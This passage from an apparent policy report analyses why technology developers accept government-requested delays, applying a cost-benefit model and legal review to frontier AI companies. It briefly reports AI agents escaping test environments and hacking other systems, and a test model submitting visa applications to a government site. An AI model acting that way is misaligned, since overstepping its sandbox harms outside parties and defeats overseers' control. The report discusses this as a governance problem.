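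Scientists also find it easier to wait if they will still get credit. Wasil and colleagues suggest storing unpublished findings in private archives that record the date, much as physics journals did in 1940. But the French team had turned down similar protection in 1939, so preserving credit is not always enough. Such archives also would not make up for the sales a company loses by waiting.

A fixed end date may persuade developers to start waiting, but the wait has often lasted longer than planned. Altman expected the limits on GPT-5.6 to be brief, which probably made the request easier to accept. The flu researchers' moratorium and Planet's delay both ran far past their original time limits.

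### Weighing the cost of waiting

Most of these explanations fit into one inequality. A developer that weighs costs against benefits will wait when

**D < p × F + B**

D is the developer's loss from the delay, p is the chance that officials will punish a refusal, and F is the developer's loss from that punishment. B is the value of cooperating, which can include goodwill, useful advice, protection from lawsuits and whatever value the developer places on preventing harm.

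Suppose officials ask a company to delay a product for four weeks, which would cost it $5 million a week, or $20 million in total. The company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that officials will respond to a refusal by imposing a licence requirement that would cost it $60 million, so the expected penalty for refusing is $12 million. It values cooperation at another $12 million, half for goodwill and half for keeping a dangerous product off the market while officials prepare. The company waits because these add up to $24 million, which is more than the delay would cost.

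Now suppose a rival will release a similar product during those four weeks. The company would lose customers worth another $15 million, so D rises to $35 million. Its delay would no longer keep the danger off the market, so B falls to $6 million. The expected penalty and the benefits now total $18 million, which is less than D, so the company refuses.

Officials relying on threats alone would have to raise the chance of punishment from 20 per cent to more than 48 per cent to change that decision. They could also hold back the rival, which would restore the original calculation. If the company is unsure what its rival will do, it will wait only if it thinks the chance of a rival release is below about 19 per cent. Joliot worried similarly about rival laboratories in 1939.

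The same numbers help explain why pauses often run past their end dates. At the start, the company would refuse a five-week delay because the delay would cost $25 million. After four weeks, though, it has lost $20 million that it cannot recover. If officials then ask for one more week, the company compares another $5 million with the penalty and loss of goodwill it still risks. It will probably agree, and may do so again the following week.

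A review can also hurt a company after the pause ends. When Fable 5 returned, it passed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8 model, according to the risk analysis company RANE (2026). A developer that expects lasting changes like this should include them in D.

The inequality is useful for working out what would change a decision, but it cannot show which explanation is correct, because anyone can make it fit a past decision by choosing a suitable value for B.

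### Responsible Care

Research on the chemical industry provides a stronger test of voluntary restraint because it compares companies that made a promise with those that did not. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, created the Responsible Care programme. Public opinion of the industry had worsened during the 1980s, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people.

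The association required its members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association did not require outside checks. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers used the toxic emissions that facilities had to report to the EPA, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals, and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and part of the industry.

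Members did not improve faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. Companies with high emissions for their type of business were more likely to join.

Total emissions, adjusted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Someone who compared only the members' emissions before and after they joined might therefore have credited the programme with reductions that would have happened anyway. Observers could make a similar mistake about pauses, since a company may announce a delay that it needed for its own testing.

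King and Lenox could not rule out every other explanation. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at the start, and the models explained only a small part of the differences in how much companies improved. Still, the results suggest that meetings, advice and embarrassment were not enough to make members do better than other companies.

King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that promotes safety at American nuclear plants. The institute was backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice showed the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who considered the institute very successful and called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".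 They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know what companies are doing and do not belong to the industry.

King later reached a similar view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business. He wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and also need clear and impartial checks.

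These findings apply better to long-term promises than to short pauses. Outsiders can usually see whether a company has started selling a product, but they cannot easily see whether it has improved its safety practices or stopped an experiment. A company may therefore keep a promise to delay a release even if it would neglect a promise to monitor its own research.

### The missing cases

The thirteen cases are too few to separate these explanations with much confidence. Most are American, and they come from fields with different laws and customs. Several explanations also tend to appear together. Governments usually gain powers over work that people already consider dangerous, so a developer may comply because of the law, the danger or both.

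Officials may also save legal threats for developers who resist, as they did with Anthropic, and ask politely when they expect a developer to agree. Threats could then seem less effective than they are, and polite requests more effective, because officials would use threats mainly in the hardest cases.

An unknown number of other cases remain secret. A company that postpones a product after a phone call may never mention it, and many refusals probably go unrecorded too. The best-known cases may be unusual, since many became public because of a lawsuit, a congressional hearing or an angry company.

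Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons states built and forget the projects states abandoned. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. People may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even if its developers stopped for political or moral reasons.

In a comment on his ongoing research, Maas says he has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though many need further investigation. His published examples mostly concern states and their own projects, and some projects ended because of cost or bureaucratic disputes. These examples show that developers often leave technologies unbuilt, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a private company will wait when a government asks. To measure that, researchers would need a record of every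 request, including those that developers refused.

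## Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI developers?

Only some of these conditions hold for frontier AI developers. The US government can threaten them with export controls, and it has only a few leading companies to persuade. But these companies do not depend on research grants, a delay costs them far more than it cost most earlier developers, and the main American testing body is small and increasingly close to the White House. Developers will probably accept short delays, as OpenAI did in June 2026, but they are much less likely to wait several months unless a law requires it.

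### How far export controls reach

The June order against Anthropic was the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. How often officials could repeat it depends on whether they try to control the model's weights, its answers, or any use of it.

The legal case is clearest for weights. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, so giving them to a foreigner is much like handing over a blueprint. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that put some weights under export control, but the Trump administration abandoned it. For a company with a closed model, a new rule would affect foreign employees but not ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns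 that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government, and make it harder for American companies to hire.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks officials could also treat some of a model's answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items can include software for cyberattacks. If a model explains how to build such software, its explanation might count as technology. But as Harvard Law Review points out, the June letter covered the models themselves, regardless of whether their answers were dangerous.

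Officials have the weakest case for controlling all use of a model. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls it novel to treat access as an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to cover remote access. On 15 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by renting computers in other countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The announcement mentions chips and servers but not models, so it doesn't settle whether a question typed into Claude is an export.

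Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review called it novel and uncertain. Plausible authority is enough for a hold of two or three weeks, which would probably end before a court ruled on it. The doubts would matter much more over six months, because a company would have time to sue.

Other federal powers fit no better. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, but Congress exempted "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Export rules exempt published research and widely disseminated software. Weights that anyone can download seem to fit the software exemption better than a paid service does. A company that keeps its methods secret cannot use the exemption for published research, so Commerce could in principle require the company to get a licence before sharing those methods with foreign staff.

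Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that the June executive order's rejection of licensing means nothing if officials can severely restrict a model after launch. That is too strong, since developers can still launch without permission, but the possibility of later restrictions gives them a reason to ask first.

### Is a model protected speech?

The digital rights group EFF challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish the principle that code is speech under the First Amendment. EFF argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns, especially when officials act without clear standards, but it accepts that serious cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules.

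As with earlier technologies, the First Amendment argument is strongest for a research paper. Published weights are a harder case, because they resemble both the encryption code of the 1990s and a working machine. A paid service that hacks into computers on request looks more like conduct than speech. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects developing or releasing a model, so developers cannot rely on that protection when deciding whether to refuse a government request.

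### Europe and the American states

The European Commission has clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a launch, but they have reason to consult it, just as Google consulted Irish officials about Bard.

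Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so does not cover such tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers begin only when a product approaches the market.

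American states mostly require disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in July.

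None of these laws requires a company to wait while an official examines a model. A developer can publish its framework, launch on schedule and report any incident afterwards. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

In October the White House also began demanding incident reports, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Aydogan (2026) writes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that officials said disclosing and fixing security incidents was now mandatory for all AI companies but named no penalty in their statement.

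Congress is considering stronger powers. A bipartisan House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A bill drafted by Senate negotiators in September would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on developers (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, which might attract companies that dislike following several sets of rules. But President Trump opposes federal AI legislation, so the bills are probably a weaker reason to cooperate than the export-control letter was.

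| Power | What it covers | Must developers wait for approval? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Weights most clearly, ordinary use least | Only if officials impose a licence | Doubtful legal basis for ordinary use |
| Executive order of 2 June | Models with strong cyber capabilities | No | Voluntary |
| White House reporting demand | Security incidents | No | No stated penalty |
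| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market | No | May not cover research |
| State laws | Safety frameworks, incidents, later audits | No | Disclosure only |
| Senate draft | Models judged unsafe | Government could block them | Not yet law |

### Private money and public contracts

American officials stopped some virus research for three years by withholding grants. They cannot stop AI training that way, because frontier developers get their money from customers and investors. Delays are also far more expensive for these companies. The *Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026, or nearly $1 billion a week.

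A planned sale of shares can make a company more or less willing to delay a release for government review. Investors may worry if a rival launches first, but they may worry more about an open fight with the government. That concern was one of Anthropic's reasons to negotiate in June. The effect of share sales is hard to separate from that of ordinary market conditions. Semafor noted that OpenAI was considering delaying its own share offering at about the time the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6, but the reported reasons were an unsteady stock market and SpaceX's volatile first days of trading.

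The government has some influence over AI developers because it buys AI. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers that staying out of the voluntary review may put them at a disadvantage in winning federal contracts and cause them to miss early access to the government's cybersecurity resources. A company with billions in private revenue can bear losing one contract, but the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the much worse loss of every customer that works for the government.

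### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it asked the company to remove its restrictions and let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

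On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

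Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company, finding that officials had unlawfully punished it for criticising them and had denied it a fair process. The law officials cited in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier,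 but did not accept that it could tell contractors to boycott the company.

A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, ruling 2-1 that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

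On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

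The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions from Anthropic, not a pause. The California ruling concerned retaliation for speech, so it offers little guidance on whether officials may delay a model. But other developers could see how much a refusal might hurt them and how long a remedy might take. Anthropic waited six months for its California judgment. In April, the appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because it saw a limited financial risk to one company during a war.

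The dispute is also evidence that financial pressure does not always make a developer comply. Anthropic refused even though it expected to lose far more than the contract was worth. In June it complied with the Commerce Department within hours, but that order was binding and backed by criminal penalties, and Anthropic had less objection in principle to protecting people from cyberattacks.

### Few leaders, with others close behind

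Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models in late 2026. All three are American, so officials in Washington can contact them in an afternoon and have some power over each. The physicists of 1939 needed to persuade only two main teams, but the teams were in different countries and no government was asking either to wait.

The best open models come from Chinese companies, which are some months behind the American leaders and which American officials cannot order to wait. That gap is probably wide enough that if an American company delays a release for a two-week review, the new capability won't become widely available in the meantime. During a six-month delay, a Chinese company might release something similar and make much of the waiting pointless. An American company would also worry about domestic rivals, which could overtake it much sooner.

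Developers could reduce this fear by agreeing to postpone new models together, but such an agreement could break antitrust law even if their motive was safety. The risk is much smaller if each company answers a government request without making a deal with the others.

Officials could solve part of this problem with the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The Act also lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. A joint pause would have to fit the Act's purposes, and the government would have to want one. A law that delayed all comparable models would be simpler because companies wouldn't need an agreement.

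### Professional norms

AI researchers don't need a license to practice, as doctors do, so they can't lose one for helping to release a dangerous model. But the field has norms of caution, and some employees act on them. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that led the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, against the Pentagon. AI companies compete for these people, so managers have a practical reason to listen to their concerns.

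Published safety policies are less dependable because a company can rewrite them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. By September Amodei was calling for slower development, and Anthropic delayed its next model soon afterwards. In November the organisers of a critical statement cited the February decision against the company. Anthropic may have had good reasons both for dropping the commitments and for delaying the model, but a government could not have based its plans on either decision.

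A norm of caution can also make a company less willing to obey officials. Most of the developers who refused requests in earlier cases wanted to publish or sell something that others thought dangerous. Anthropic, by contrast, told the Pentagon that giving up its last restrictions would contradict its founding purpose. A company with strong views about safety may therefore accept a delay to test a model and still reject the same government's next demand.

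### Who would do the reviewing?

A developer gains more from a review if the reviewers are competent and predictable. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI takes in $10 million in under two hours, at the revenue reported in November. One director of the centre was hired and dismissed within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director.

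The centre has had better access to models than its size suggests. Companies let it test unreleased systems, and during the June dispute it had the standing to reject Anthropic's first repairs. The NSA can supply classified tests and experienced hackers. But a small staff that can examine one model closely for two weeks would struggle if several companies submitted models at once, or if officials also wanted continuous checks on training.

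The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

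Critics fear that political officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more money and attention, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, named using his preferred term for AI, and had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers.

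Either outcome is possible, but the critics' fear is hard to dismiss because the centre no longer publishes its results, so outsiders can't compare its findings with the administration's decisions. A company that expects political treatment may also cooperate out of fear while placing little value on the review. It may then delay its work, but it has a reason to show reviewers as little as possible.

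The secret framework for reviewing models raises a similar problem. A coalition of more than 25 members, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, has asked the White House to publish it. The coalition complains that secrecy favours the largest companies, because officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews, as Stan reported. The White House had earlier said that it need not share every unclassified document, but this does not address the complaint about fairness.

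### Models used inside the company

A physicist who withheld a paper in 1940 kept the result from nearly everyone who might use it. But when an AI company delays only a model's release, its employees can still use the model to write software and help develop the next one. The model can also cause harm if it escapes its restrictions during a test.

This has also happened outside OpenAI. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, 19 of them in August. Officials processed none of them. The harm was slight, but a review in the last month before release could not have prevented it, because the model was acting on the outside world while it was still being tested.

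The US government's review is aimed mainly at models close to release, and the state laws rely on disclosure. Export controls may reach further inside a company than either. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models. But nationality is a poor guide to danger, because an American employee could have kept using the same model for the same work, and a nationality check can't be applied to a model acting on its own.

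To review internal use, officials would need to know when a company had trained a powerful model, what its employees were doing with it, and whether its monitoring worked. They would also have to repeat the review, since a company can give a model new tools or permissions at any time. Few of the earlier reviews offer a precedent. The closest is NIH's review of recombinant DNA research, in which the agency set conditions for the experiments themselves and sometimes inspected the facility.

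Governments' work is also easier with AI in one respect, because a company can withdraw a closed model after launch. Officials can let a launch go ahead and still intervene if they find a problem, though this would disrupt customers who have come to depend on the model. Greenberg Traurig warns that businesses may have built a model into many of their own tools, some of which may switch to the newest version automatically.

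### Would a developer wait two weeks, or six months?

The inequality from the previous section gives a rough answer. A developer waits if the cost of delay, D, is less than the expected punishment for refusing, p × F, plus the benefits of cooperating, B.

The figures here are assumptions for an imaginary company with revenue of $50 billion a year:

- A new model would add $200 million a week in sales, about a fifth of current revenue.
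- A two-week delay loses no customers permanently. A six-month delay loses customers worth $3 billion to rivals.
- The company sees a 30 per cent chance that officials will punish a refusal.
- Punishment would cost $1.5 billion. This equals 3 per cent of annual revenue, the most that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models, or seven and a half weeks of the new model's sales.
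- Cooperation is worth $150 million for a two-week review and $500 million for a six-month one, which might find more problems.

| | Two weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or delayed sales | $400 million | $5.2 billion |
| Customers lost to rivals | None | $3 billion |
| **Cost of waiting (D)** | **$400 million** | **$8.2 billion** |
| Expected punishment (p × F) | $450 million | $450 million |
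| Benefits of cooperating (B) | $150 million | $500 million |
| **Total reason to wait** | **$600 million** | **$950 million** |
| Decision | Wait | Refuse |

With the two-week benefits, the company would wait up to three weeks. A 30-day review would cost it about $860 million if the review delayed the launch by all 30 days, so it would refuse. If it could run its own final tests during the first two weeks of the review, the added delay would cost about $460 million and it would agree. Officials can make a 30-day review much easier to accept by starting it while the company is still running those tests.

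The two-week result also depends on the punishment being worse than the delay. If the company expected only an order imposing the same two-week wait, the expected punishment would fall to $120 million, its total incentive to wait would be $270 million, and it would refuse. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was a stronger threat because it had no end date and took away products that customers were already using.

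A stronger threat of the same kind would not be enough to make the company wait six months. Even if punishment were certain, waiting would be worth only $2 billion to the company and would cost it $8.2 billion. If every rival waited too, the cost would still be $5.2 billion. At a 30 per cent chance of punishment, officials would have to threaten a loss of nearly $26 billion, about half the company's annual revenue. A long delay would also take up much of a model's useful life, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only five months after Fable 5.

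These results would change if the company thought its model was dangerous. If it valued preventing the harm at more than $8.2 billion, it would wait six months without any threat. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public before any official asked it to, although it kept some of the commercial benefit by giving selected organisations access.
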